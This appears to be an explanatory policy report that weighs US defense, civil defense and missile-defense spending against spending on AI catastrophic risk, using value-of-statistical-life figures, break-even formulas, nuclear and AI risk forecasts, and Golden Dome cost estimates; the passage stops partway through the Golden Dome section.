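# Defense and civil defense budgets as a benchmark for spending on AI risk

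## Two ways governments decide what protection is worth

Governments use very different procedures to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. When a US agency wants to require guardrails on a type of road or filters on smokestacks, its economists usually estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent, put a dollar value on each, and compare the total with the rule's cost. For an army or a missile shield, officials instead describe adversaries and missions, the armed services request the forces they think those missions need, and Congress appropriates the money.

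Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) falls between defense and safety regulation. Some researchers think advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large share of a population. That harm would be on the scale of a major war, but many of the measures against it, such as testing models, research, and technical standards, are more like the work of a safety regulator. AI safety spending is spending to measure or lower the risk of severe harm from AI, not to build or use AI. Governments spend very little on it compared with defense, so people who want more AI safety spending have a reason to cite defense budgets. The question is whether defense spending is a sound benchmark for AI safety spending, and a better one than the value that regulators put on a life.

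### The value of a statistical life

Regulators use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the sum they count as the benefit of preventing one expected death. It is a rate at which people trade money against small changes in their own risk of dying, not the price of a particular person's life. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed at work over a year in return for $1,420 more in pay. The group can expect one extra death, and its members together receive $14.2 million, which is the group's VSL.

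Economists get most of their estimates from wages. In the simplest version they fit an equation of the form

w = a + b × r + (other factors)

where w is a worker's yearly pay, r is the yearly probability of death in that job, and the other factors include education, experience and industry. The coefficient b, the extra pay per unit of probability, is the VSL. The method rests on what people do and not on what they claim in a survey, which is its main attraction. It also has well-known weaknesses. Workers may misjudge the dangers of a job or have no safer job on offer, and people who choose dangerous work may mind danger less than others do.

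Federal guidance on regulatory analysis cites studies that put the value of a statistical life (VSL) between $1 million and $10 million but does not specify which value agencies should use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. Agencies therefore set their own. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with figures current to March 2026) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department has kept its 2013 method and adjusts the number for inflation and real income growth, so the 56 percent rise does not reflect any new finding about how people weigh risk.

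A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the VSL by the number of deaths a rule would prevent. If a rule costs industry $500 million a year and prevents 50 deaths a year, a VSL of $14.2 million puts the benefit at $710 million a year, and the rule passes. With a VSL of $5 million, which is well within the range of the older studies, the benefit is $250 million and the rule fails.

Analysts also discount benefits that arrive later. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) stays at $14.2 million, a death prevented 30 years from now counts today as about $5.9 million at a discount rate of 3 percent, and about $1.9 million at 7 percent. For a program whose benefits are decades away, the discount rate can matter more than the VSL.

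The VSL also may not hold for large risks, because wage studies observe people who face small ones. People would not necessarily pay a hundred times as much to avoid a risk a hundred times larger than 1 in 10,000, since they run out of income to give up. The economist Charles Jones runs into this problem when he applies the VSL to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Starting from about $10 million per life, he finds that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US output per head.

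### The guidance now in force

The duty to run these analyses comes mainly from the president. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major rules and submit them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that reviews regulations. Rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more require the full assessment. According to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*, President Biden raised that threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump revoked the change on January 20, 2025. The office's listings from 2026 again use $100 million.

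The method is in a separate document, Circular A-4 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB issued it in 2003 and substantially revised it in November 2023. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 one. A companion circular, A-94, covers cost-benefit analysis of federal spending programs. OMB Director Vought (2025) withdrew its 2023 version and restored the 1992 one in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*.

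The return to the older texts matters for catastrophes in two respects, one of which is the discount rate. According to Cordes (2026), *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, the 2003 circular's default rate is 7 percent, while the 2023 draft had proposed 1.7 percent. Cordes, who reviewed that draft for OMB, thought 1.7 percent was too low and 3 percent easier to defend. At 1.7 percent, the death prevented 30 years from now would be valued at about $8.6 million, more than four times as much as at 7 percent.

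The other respect is geography. Under the 2003 circular, an analysis should focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and agencies report effects abroad separately. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. If an event killed one person in ten everywhere, some 800 million people would die, but only about 34 million of them would count in the main US analysis. As Cordes points out, Americans seem willing to pay something for benefits to foreigners, though probably less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit, so a US government that followed its citizens' wishes would use a figure somewhere between the two counts.

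Regulatory decisions do not depend on the VSL alone. Executive Order 14192 also tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it caps the total cost of new rules. The cap applies regardless of benefits, so a rule whose benefits are ten times its costs still uses up the agency's allowance unless a statute or the OMB director makes room for it. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of its air rules, saying the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. The agency can do this because, as Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* explains, the practice rests on executive orders, while the Clean Air Act directs it to set standards without weighing industry's costs against monetized health benefits. The VSL is therefore a convention of the executive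 branch, and a president can loosen it.

### How Congress and the Pentagon settle a defense budget

Executive Order 12866's definition of a regulation excludes rules that pertain to "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States", except procurement rules and rules on the import or export of non-defense goods. Rules with security aims can still go to review. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department sent the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs a rule on export controls for critical technologies. Executive Order 14192 has a broader exemption that also covers national security, homeland security and immigration.

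Even without the exemption, the review order would not govern a defense budget, because a budget is not a regulation. The closest guidance is Circular A-94, whose 1992 text treats alternative defense systems as a typical case for cost-effectiveness analysis, in which the analyst takes the goal as given and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. If two missiles can destroy the same target, the analyst can compare their prices without deciding what destroying it is worth.

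The administration sets defense goals in published strategy documents that name adversaries and missions. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services turn these into plans for forces and multi-year spending, often sized to the most damaging plausible threat, a practice known as worst-case planning. The Secretary of Defense's staff trims and reconciles the plans, the White House includes them in the president's budget request, and Congress authorizes programs in one bill and provides the money in others.

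The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies the recommended spending by naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, describing them as increasingly aligned, and pointing to thin stocks of munitions and slow procurement. To show that the total is not excessive, the committee notes that it is 3.22 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), below the Cold War average and below the 5 percent that the president asks of NATO allies. Its case for the total includes no probability of war or estimate of deaths averted. The committee tests whether the total is adequate by measuring it as a share of GDP, which shows how much effort a country makes.

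Several different figures are called the defense budget. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the administration seeks about $1.45 trillion. According to MeriTalk, a trade news outlet, $1.1 trillion of this is ordinary annual spending and $350 billion would come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority. The Senate committee's bill of November 2026 provides $1,072.7 billion, including nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted to route through reconciliation. That total excludes military construction, nuclear weapons programs and civil defense (measures that protect civilians in an attack, such as shelters and warning), which Congress funds in other bills. Comparing AI spending with the Pentagon's main appropriation therefore leaves out some of the programs most directly concerned with catastrophe.

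Congress had enacted none of this by early December 2026. The Senate text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is a draft for the committee's own use. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm briefing, reports that as of late November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. A stopgap law was keeping spending largely at fiscal 2026 levels until December 11, and Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that OMB had asked for another to last until March 31. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) notes that a separate request for $67 billion for operations connected with the Iran conflict was also pending. The $1.45 trillion is therefore the administration's request, and the final figure could be much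 lower.

### The arithmetic

A few symbols are enough to put a military program and a safety regulation on the same scale. Let C be the yearly cost of a program, d the amount by which it cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe, N the number of people the catastrophe would kill, and V the value placed on preventing one death. The program prevents d × N expected deaths a year. Dividing the cost by that number gives the implied value per life:

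implied value per life = C / (d × N)

Often nobody knows d. In that case one can fix V and ask how large d would have to be for benefits to equal cost. This is the break-even risk reduction:

break-even risk reduction = C / (N × V)

A hypothetical program costs $3 billion a year and guards against a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. If it lowers the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, it prevents 100 expected deaths a year, and the implied value per life is $30 million. If each life is instead valued at the Transportation Department's $14.2 million, the program must lower the yearly probability by about 1 in 47,300 to break even. It achieves less than half of that, which matches the first result, since $30 million is a little more than twice $14.2 million. The two formulas always agree in this way, but the first leaves the reader to judge whether the implied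 value per life is reasonable, and the second whether the program can achieve the break-even risk reduction.

| Cut in yearly probability | Expected deaths prevented per year | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | $3 million |
| 1 in 47,300 | about 211 | $14.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $30 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | $300 million |

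The table holds the program's cost and the death toll constant, so whether the program is good value depends only on d, the quantity that is hardest to observe. The break-even form is useful because it replaces an unanswerable question (how much does the program reduce the risk?) with a more manageable one (could it plausibly reduce the risk by this much?). No program can remove more risk than exists, so if the whole yearly probability of the catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the invented program could not break even at $14.2 million per life however well it worked.

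Forecasters tend to state risks per decade or per century, but the formulas use yearly probabilities. If the yearly probability p is constant, the probability over T years is 1 − (1 − p)^T, so a 10 percent risk over a century corresponds to about 0.105 percent a year. Civil defense mostly reduces the number of deaths in an attack, not the probability of one. The expected deaths it prevents each year are p × S, where S is the number of people it would save in an attack. Shelters that would save 1 million people, against an attack with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000, prevent 1,000 expected deaths a year.

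Catastrophes also destroy wealth. If the damage apart from deaths is D dollars, the break-even risk reduction falls to C / (N × V + D). In the invented case, $10 trillion of damage lowers it only from 1 in 47,300 to about 1 in 50,700, because 10 million deaths valued at $14.2 million each already total $142 trillion. For events this deadly, the result depends mainly on the value assigned to each life.

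### Why an average does not price the next dollar

This analysis treats a program as a single purchase, but budgets grow and shrink in increments. Suppose the first $500 million of the invented program buys warning sensors that cut the yearly probability by 8 in a million, and the remaining $2.5 billion buys equipment that cuts it by another 2 in a million, for the total of 1 in 100,000 assumed above. The program's average cost is still $30 million per expected death prevented, but the sensors prevent 80 expected deaths a year at $6.25 million each, while the equipment prevents 20 at $125 million each.

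At a VSL of $14.2 million, the program as a whole fails the test, but cancelling all of it would also eliminate the sensors, which pass easily. If a budget of C reduces risk by R(C), the average effect is R(C)/C and the marginal effect is the slope R′(C). Spending should rise until N × V × R′(C) = 1, a condition that depends on the marginal effect rather than the average. At that point, one more dollar buys one dollar's worth of prevented deaths.

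Returns do not always diminish. Half of a missile shield may stop almost nothing if an attacker can send every missile through the gap, and a research group below a certain size may produce little. In such cases, the next dollar does more than the average one. If a country spends a thousand times more on defense than on AI safety, that ratio alone does not show where an additional billion dollars would do more good. The answer depends on how much additional spending would achieve in each area, which cannot be determined from the totals in published budgets.

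### Reading a value off a budget

The defense benchmark infers the worth of a goal from what a government spends on it, assuming the spending was a considered choice. This method can be called revealed valuation. Economists infer the VSL in a similar way from workers' choices, but they have much better evidence, because wage studies cover many workers in many jobs with measured death rates. For defense, there is only one budget per country each year and no count of the wars it prevented.

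A budget alone therefore reveals little about how much a government values a life. A government that pays $3 billion for the invented program might value a life at $3 million and believe that the program cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 10,000, or it might value a life at $300 million and believe in a cut of 1 in a million. To calculate a value per life from a military program's budget, an analyst needs a separate estimate of how much the program reduces the risk, and any uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the result.

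If the probabilities were known and officials had compared each increment of protection with its price, the price of the last increment would best indicate how much they valued a life. A government that knowingly bought that increment at $125 million per life saved must value a life at no less than that, while an outsider who saw only the total would infer $30 million. If the officials never made the comparison, the purchase may show only that they didn't check whether the last increment was worth its price.

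Such inferences are uncertain even with good data, as the Covid-19 pandemic illustrates. Jones observes that the United States in effect spent about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. With GDP at about $21 trillion and a population of about 330 million, that is about $840 billion to counter a risk of a million deaths, or about $850,000 per life saved if the response averted all of them. If it averted a tenth, the figure is $8.5 million, close to the official VSL at the time. Part of the lost activity also came from people who chose to stay home, so it is unclear whose valuation the figure reflects.

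Congresses and presidents of both parties have openly renewed military spending for decades, despite competing claims on the budget, which suggests that the public wants protection from rare disasters and will pay for it. But the money also buys influence abroad, jobs in particular districts and readiness for small wars, and any of these may account for part of the total. The comparison also doesn't show which budget a government should change. If defense turned out to cost $100 million per expected life saved and AI safety $1 million, a government could restore consistency by spending more on AI safety, less on defense, or some of each.

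Cost-benefit analysis does indicate whether to spend more or less, which is much of its appeal to Shulman and Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. They point out that governments already use it routinely, and argue that it supports far more spending on catastrophic risk even if one counts only people alive today. Voters can accept that premise more readily than an argument from the interests of future generations. They also note that estimates of the risk need not be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value, which is break-even reasoning. But their argument still requires an estimate of how far a given program lowers the risk, which is especially hard to produce for AI. Defense planners routinely commit money without such an estimate. If AI safety budgets have to wait for a credible one, they may stay small however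 great the danger. Following defense practice could instead let them grow large with no way to tell whether the money reduces the risk. Which practice is the better guide for AI risk depends a good deal on which of these errors is more likely and which would do more harm.

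## How likely and how deadly nuclear war and AI catastrophe are judged to be

The break-even formula needs the yearly probability of a catastrophe and the number of people it would kill, neither of which appears in budget documents. For nuclear war and AI, both numbers come mostly from judgment. Researchers have polled experts, multiplied guessed probabilities for each step in a chain of events, and modeled particular ways a war could start. Their estimates cover different events over different periods, so the first step in comparing them is to convert them to yearly probabilities. If the risk is constant, a 20 percent chance over ten years is 1 − 0.8^(1/10), or about 2.2 percent a year.

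### Estimates of nuclear war

That 20 percent comes from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar 2005). Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 security experts and received 85 replies. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance of a nuclear attack within five years and 20 percent within ten. Opinions varied widely. Of the 82 who answered the five-year question, six put the risk at or near zero and nine put it at 50 percent or more. The question covered a nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world, and most respondents thought terrorists were more likely than governments to carry it out. The 2.2 percent is therefore closer to the yearly chance of losing one city than to the chance of a nuclear war. No attack came in the following decade, but this is weak evidence about whether the estimate was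 right, because the median respondent had thought that outcome 80 percent likely.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, took a method from reactor and aircraft safety. Engineers estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by splitting it into steps, some of which have happened. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, applied this to a single route to war, a superpower crisis over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis (6 percent a year), of which one did (one in three). For the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon he took 10 to 50 percent, relying on what President Kennedy and his advisers later said about 1962. His published result, Hellman reports, was a yearly probability of full-scale war between 0.02 and 0.5 percent, which implies another 10 to 50 percent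 for the last step, from first use to full-scale war:

low: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

high: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005

Hellman regards this range as a lower bound because it leaves out every crisis that does not involve Cuba. In a later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he puts the yearly risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at about 1 percent, with a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent. He reaches this estimate by ruling out 10 percent a year as too high, since the world had survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence, and 0.1 percent as too low. A yearly risk of 0.1 percent would mean about a thousand years of safety, even though some fifteen crises like the one in 1962 would occur in that time at the historical rate.

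The first half of this argument is much stronger than the second. At 10 percent a year, the chance of 66 years without a nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000. At 1 percent it is 52 percent, and at 0.1 percent it is 94 percent, so the record does little to help choose between Hellman's estimate and one ten times lower. His lower limit depends on how dangerous a Cuban-style crisis is. Fifteen such crises would almost certainly produce a war if each had the one-in-three chance at the bottom of Kennedy's range, but would do so only 14 percent of the time if each had the 1 percent chance that Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recalled. Hellman discounts Bundy's figure, with some reason, because the Americans did not know at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes.

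Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, looked at one kind of war in more detail, a US or Russian launch in response to a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works down from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. Where several conditions must hold together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and where any of several events would be enough, the analyst adds their rates. The expected number of launches per year is

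x = Σ (rate of each type of alarm × probability of each further condition)

Suppose, for illustration, that there are two serious alarms a year, that 5 percent of them reach the president, and that a president who receives one launches 10 percent of the time. The chance of a launch is then 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01, or about 1 percent a year. Barrett and colleagues did not know the real values, so they gave each input a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times. The median result was 0.9 percent a year and the mean was 2 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median drops to 0.3 percent.

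The probability that a leader would launch is the input that matters most to a skeptic. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching, in Russia in 1995, and he did not launch. For events that have never occurred, they used a statistical rule that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After a single case without a launch, the rule gives an average probability of one in three for the next case, which is mostly a product of the starting assumption. Their 0.9 percent also does not confirm Hellman's 1 percent, because they took their crisis frequencies from his work, and his figure covers all causes of war while theirs covers one.

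*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the largest survey of nuclear experts. Respondents estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median was 5 percent among 110 nuclear experts and 1 percent among 41 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over roughly 21 years, these come to 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. The top of that range is just under 1 percent a year, so Hellman's figure is at the high end of expert opinion.

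The study also estimates how much particular measures would reduce the risk, which is rare. The median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network among all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 percent, and that giving a nonprofit $500 million to campaign for the network would raise its chance of adoption from 15 to 25 percent. Multiplying the medians gives 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 10 million, or 12,500 expected deaths prevented, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians give about $420,000 each. Both figures are far below the Transportation Department's $14.2 million, but the calculation leaves out the cost of the network and relies on opinions about a policy that was one of the respondents' two favorites.

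### Death tolls from nuclear war

The Hiroshima bomb, of about 15 kilotons, killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945. Many modern warheads are several times more powerful, and many cities are denser. In a *Nature Food* paper on famine after nuclear war, Xia and colleagues (2022) use one scenario in which 100 weapons of 15 kilotons kill 27 million people in India and Pakistan, or 270,000 per weapon. In another, 250 weapons of 100 kilotons kill 127 million, or about 500,000 per weapon.

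A limited strike could avoid cities and still kill millions through fallout. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, estimated that a Soviet attack on missile silos would kill roughly 2 to 20 million people in the US, depending on the weapons, the wind and how many people found shelter. For an attack that also hit cities and industry, it estimated 70 to 160 million deaths. The US population has grown by about half since then.

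Famine could kill far more people than the explosions. Smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Xia and colleagues estimate that the 100-weapon war would leave about 255 million people without food by the end of the second year. They estimate that a full war between the United States and Russia would kill 360 million people directly and leave more than 5 billion others without food.

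The famine estimates are the most disputed numbers in the subject. They are based on the assumptions that the international food trade stops and that farmers do not switch crops. They also depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. A Los Alamos group that simulated a regional war in 2018 found that much less soot got that high and that there was little lasting cooling. A National Academies review in 2025 found large gaps in the evidence at most steps between the fires and the harvest. The famine toll of a full exchange could plausibly be small or in the billions.

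### Estimates of AI catastrophe

The most cited figures for AI are from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters to estimate the chances of several catastrophes, including AI killing at least one person in ten by 2100. Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter calling for AI safety spending in proportion to military spending, lists the medians: 2.13 percent for superforecasters, 12 percent for AI specialists, 6.16 percent for experts in other fields and 5 percent for the public. Although participants had incentives to persuade one another, the estimates of the superforecasters and the AI specialists hardly converged.

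The tournament is old, but unlike in later work, its forecasters answered nearly the same question about nuclear weapons as about AI. According to Williams and colleagues, nuclear specialists gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill one person in ten by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4 percent. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe of this size was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. The AI specialists' estimate for AI was one and a half times the nuclear specialists' estimate for nuclear weapons. Each group of specialists may overrate the danger it studies, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it. There were also only 12 nuclear specialists. Even so, the estimates for the two risks are within a factor of two of each other in both comparisons.

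| Source | Event | As stated | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, median | Nuclear attack anywhere | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | yearly | about 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | yearly | 0.9% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 5% by 2045 | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Same | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
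| 2022 tournament, nuclear specialists | Nuclear weapons kill one in ten | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Same | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |
| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | AI kills one in ten | 12% by 2100 | 0.16% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Same | 2.13% by 2100 | 0.03% |

A constant yearly rate is only a rough approximation for nuclear war. It is a poor one for AI because the systems that worry these specialists mostly did not exist in 2022, whereas nuclear arsenals have existed for decades. If the whole 12 percent risk fell within a single 20-year period, the yearly rate during that period would be about 0.6 percent, four times the figure in the table.

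Newer estimates are mostly broader and vaguer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, within 100 years. That is about 0.05 percent a year, and the outcome need not involve mass death. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He gave no date or death toll, so nobody can convert this to a yearly rate, and it is one person's opinion about an industry he helps to lead.

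Forecasts about AI also don't estimate a death toll. The organizers chose one person in ten, about 800 million people, as the threshold rather than deriving it from a model of how AI would kill people. The upper limit is everyone, about 8 billion.

### How weak the support is

Williams and colleagues note that the evidence for good forecasters' skill comes mostly from questions that resolve within one to six months. Nobody has shown that the same people can forecast rare events decades ahead. Even on short-range questions, good forecasters can disagree. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a March 2022 exercise in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

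The war in Ukraine produced a similar split over the chance of a global war. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report from the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters gave a 0.35 percent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022. That October, in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the danger to playing Russian roulette once for every year of the war. With a six-chamber revolver, that is 17 percent a year, nearly fifty times the forecasters' figure. Even at 17 percent a year, there would be a 58 percent chance of getting through three more years of war without a nuclear war, so the absence of one has not settled even this disagreement.

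The answers do not always fit together. At a constant rate, the nuclear experts' 5 percent by 2045 implies about 1.4 percent by 2030. But the same experts gave only a 1 percent chance of a deliberate nuclear detonation by 2030 and 1.3 percent for an inadvertent one, and their median answers imply that a detonation would lead to a catastrophe 15 to 20 percent of the time. Combining these gives about 0.4 percent by 2030. Either the experts expect most of the danger after 2030, or the numbers do not add up. (Medians from different questions need not combine exactly, but the gap is large.)

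Question wording also affects estimates of AI risk. In a 2022 survey that Lee cites, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI advances would cause extinction or a comparable disaster. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control the AI, the median was 10 percent, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely.

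Defense planners leave probabilities out of their work for reasons like these. Scouras's *Framing the Questions* finds that estimates of nuclear risk differ widely, and suggests that the process of producing them may be more useful than the resulting number. This comparison needs some numbers, so the table below gives working values.

The low and middle probabilities of nuclear catastrophe come from the superforecasters and experts, respectively, in Williams and colleagues' survey, and the high one is Hellman's. For any nuclear attack, the low and middle probabilities come from the same survey's questions on deliberate and inadvertent detonations by 2030, and the high one is Lugar's. The low, middle and high AI probabilities come from the tournament's superforecasters, its experts from other fields, and its AI specialists, respectively. The high one assumes that the specialists' entire 12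 percent probability falls within 20 years. The middle death tolls for attacks on the United States are only rounded midpoints.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of any nuclear attack | 0.11% | 0.41% | 2.2% |
| Yearly probability that nuclear weapons kill over 10 million | 0.05% | 0.24% | 1% |
| Yearly probability that AI kills one person in ten | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
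| Deaths from one weapon on a city | 100,000 | 270,000 | 500,000 |
| US deaths from a strike on missile silos | 2 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| US deaths from a full attack, before famine | 70 million | 115 million | 160 million |
| World famine deaths after a US–Russian war | near zero | no agreed figure | 5 billion |
| Deaths from an AI catastrophe | 800 million | no agreed figure | 8 billion |

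## The cost of US missile defense and the attacks it could stop

Missile defense fits the break-even formula better than most military programs because its main purpose is to keep nuclear warheads from reaching the United States, and physicists and budget analysts have worked out in some detail which attacks it could stop. The spending record is also long, since presidents of both parties have funded missile defense since the 1950s.

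### Sixty years of spending

The Army's first large program, Nike-Zeus, never entered service. *A Sure-Fire Missile Defense System* (Schwartz 1996) puts its cost at more than $3 billion in 1996 dollars. A later system, Safeguard, entered service in North Dakota in the mid-1970s, where it guarded 150 nuclear missiles but no cities. According to Brookings' *Expenditures for Antimissile Systems*, it cost about $22 billion in 1996 dollars, and the Army shut it down in 1975, within months of its becoming operational, after concluding that the running costs far exceeded the limited benefits. Military officials had, unusually, weighed costs against benefits as a regulator would, but only after building the system.

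By then the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only limited defenses. President Reagan wanted much more, and in March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on defending the whole country against Soviet missiles. One of its designs, Brilliant Pebbles, would have put interceptors in orbit, an idea the Air Force had explored as early as 1961. SDI never put a working defense into orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes Brilliant Pebbles as more or less the present Golden Dome program, 35 years earlier.

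President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002 and ordered a defense against a few missiles from North Korea, Iran or Iraq, to be ready by 2004. To meet the deadline, the Pentagon exempted the program from its usual rule of testing a weapon before buying it. The resulting system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and is still the only system that protects the continental United States from intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a report by the American Physical Society, the main US organization of physicists, estimates that GMD will cost around $90 billion.

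The society took its cumulative total from the physicist Frank von Hippel. His *US Expenditures on Ballistic Missile Defense Through Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) counts $377 billion in 2020 dollars from 1962 onward, or roughly $6.3 billion a year. The society rounds the total to about $400 billion. The count is probably low because it omits all spending before 1962 and, until 2016, spending by parts of the Pentagon outside the main missile defense agency. It includes some defenses against shorter-range missiles, although the society says that most of the money went to stopping ICBMs. An older tally by Schwartz, in WMD Junction's *The Real Price of Ballistic Missile Defenses*, came to at least $274 billion by 2012, which is consistent with von Hippel's figure after nine more years of spending and inflation. None of these totals covers defenses against bombers, on which the country spent about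 another $350 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings.

### How well the interceptors work

An ICBM launched from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, the midcourse phase, and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system attacks in midcourse, when there is the most time to intercept the warhead. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which steers into the warhead's path and destroys it by colliding with it.

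Midcourse interception is difficult because a light object travels through a vacuum just as a heavy one does. An attacker can release metal-coated balloons along with the warhead, or put the warhead inside a balloon, and the defender must then work out which object to hit. The American Physical Society considers this problem unsolved and thinks North Korea could field effective decoys.

In 20 intercept tests since 1999, GMD has hit its target 11 times. The testers knew roughly what the interceptor would face. In every successful test, they chose a time of day when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark sky, and when they used decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to tell them apart by that difference. Only two tests used a target with the range of an ICBM, and none used several missiles at once. Each test costs $200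 million to $300 million, which helps explain why there have been so few.

The operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. If every interceptor had a 55 percent chance of a hit, as in the tests, and the failures were independent, four of them would stop a warhead 96 percent of the time:

1 − 0.45^4 = 0.96

At four interceptors per missile, ten missiles would use up 40 of the 44 interceptors, and there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least one warhead got through. That estimate assumes that interceptors fail independently, which they probably would not. If the kill vehicles can't tell a warhead from a balloon, all four may go after the balloon. Each convincing decoy would also use up four more interceptors, and only four would be left after the first 40.

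The Pentagon's testing office says GMD has shown it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported that the Missile Defense Agency disputed the conclusions of the physicists' report when its first edition came out that year. The two sides disagree partly about which attack to plan for, since the testing office's statement covers only simple countermeasures. Neither side claims that GMD could stop a Russian or Chinese attack.

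### What Golden Dome would cost

President Trump ordered a far more ambitious defense in January 2025. That May he said it would cost $175 billion, take three years and protect the country "close to 100%", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes*. The Pentagon has not published a design, so the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates costs for Congress, devised one that would meet the president's order. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) puts the price of developing and building this system, and running it for two decades, at roughly $1.2 trillion in 2026 dollars. CBO assumed four layers of interceptors, which are listed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

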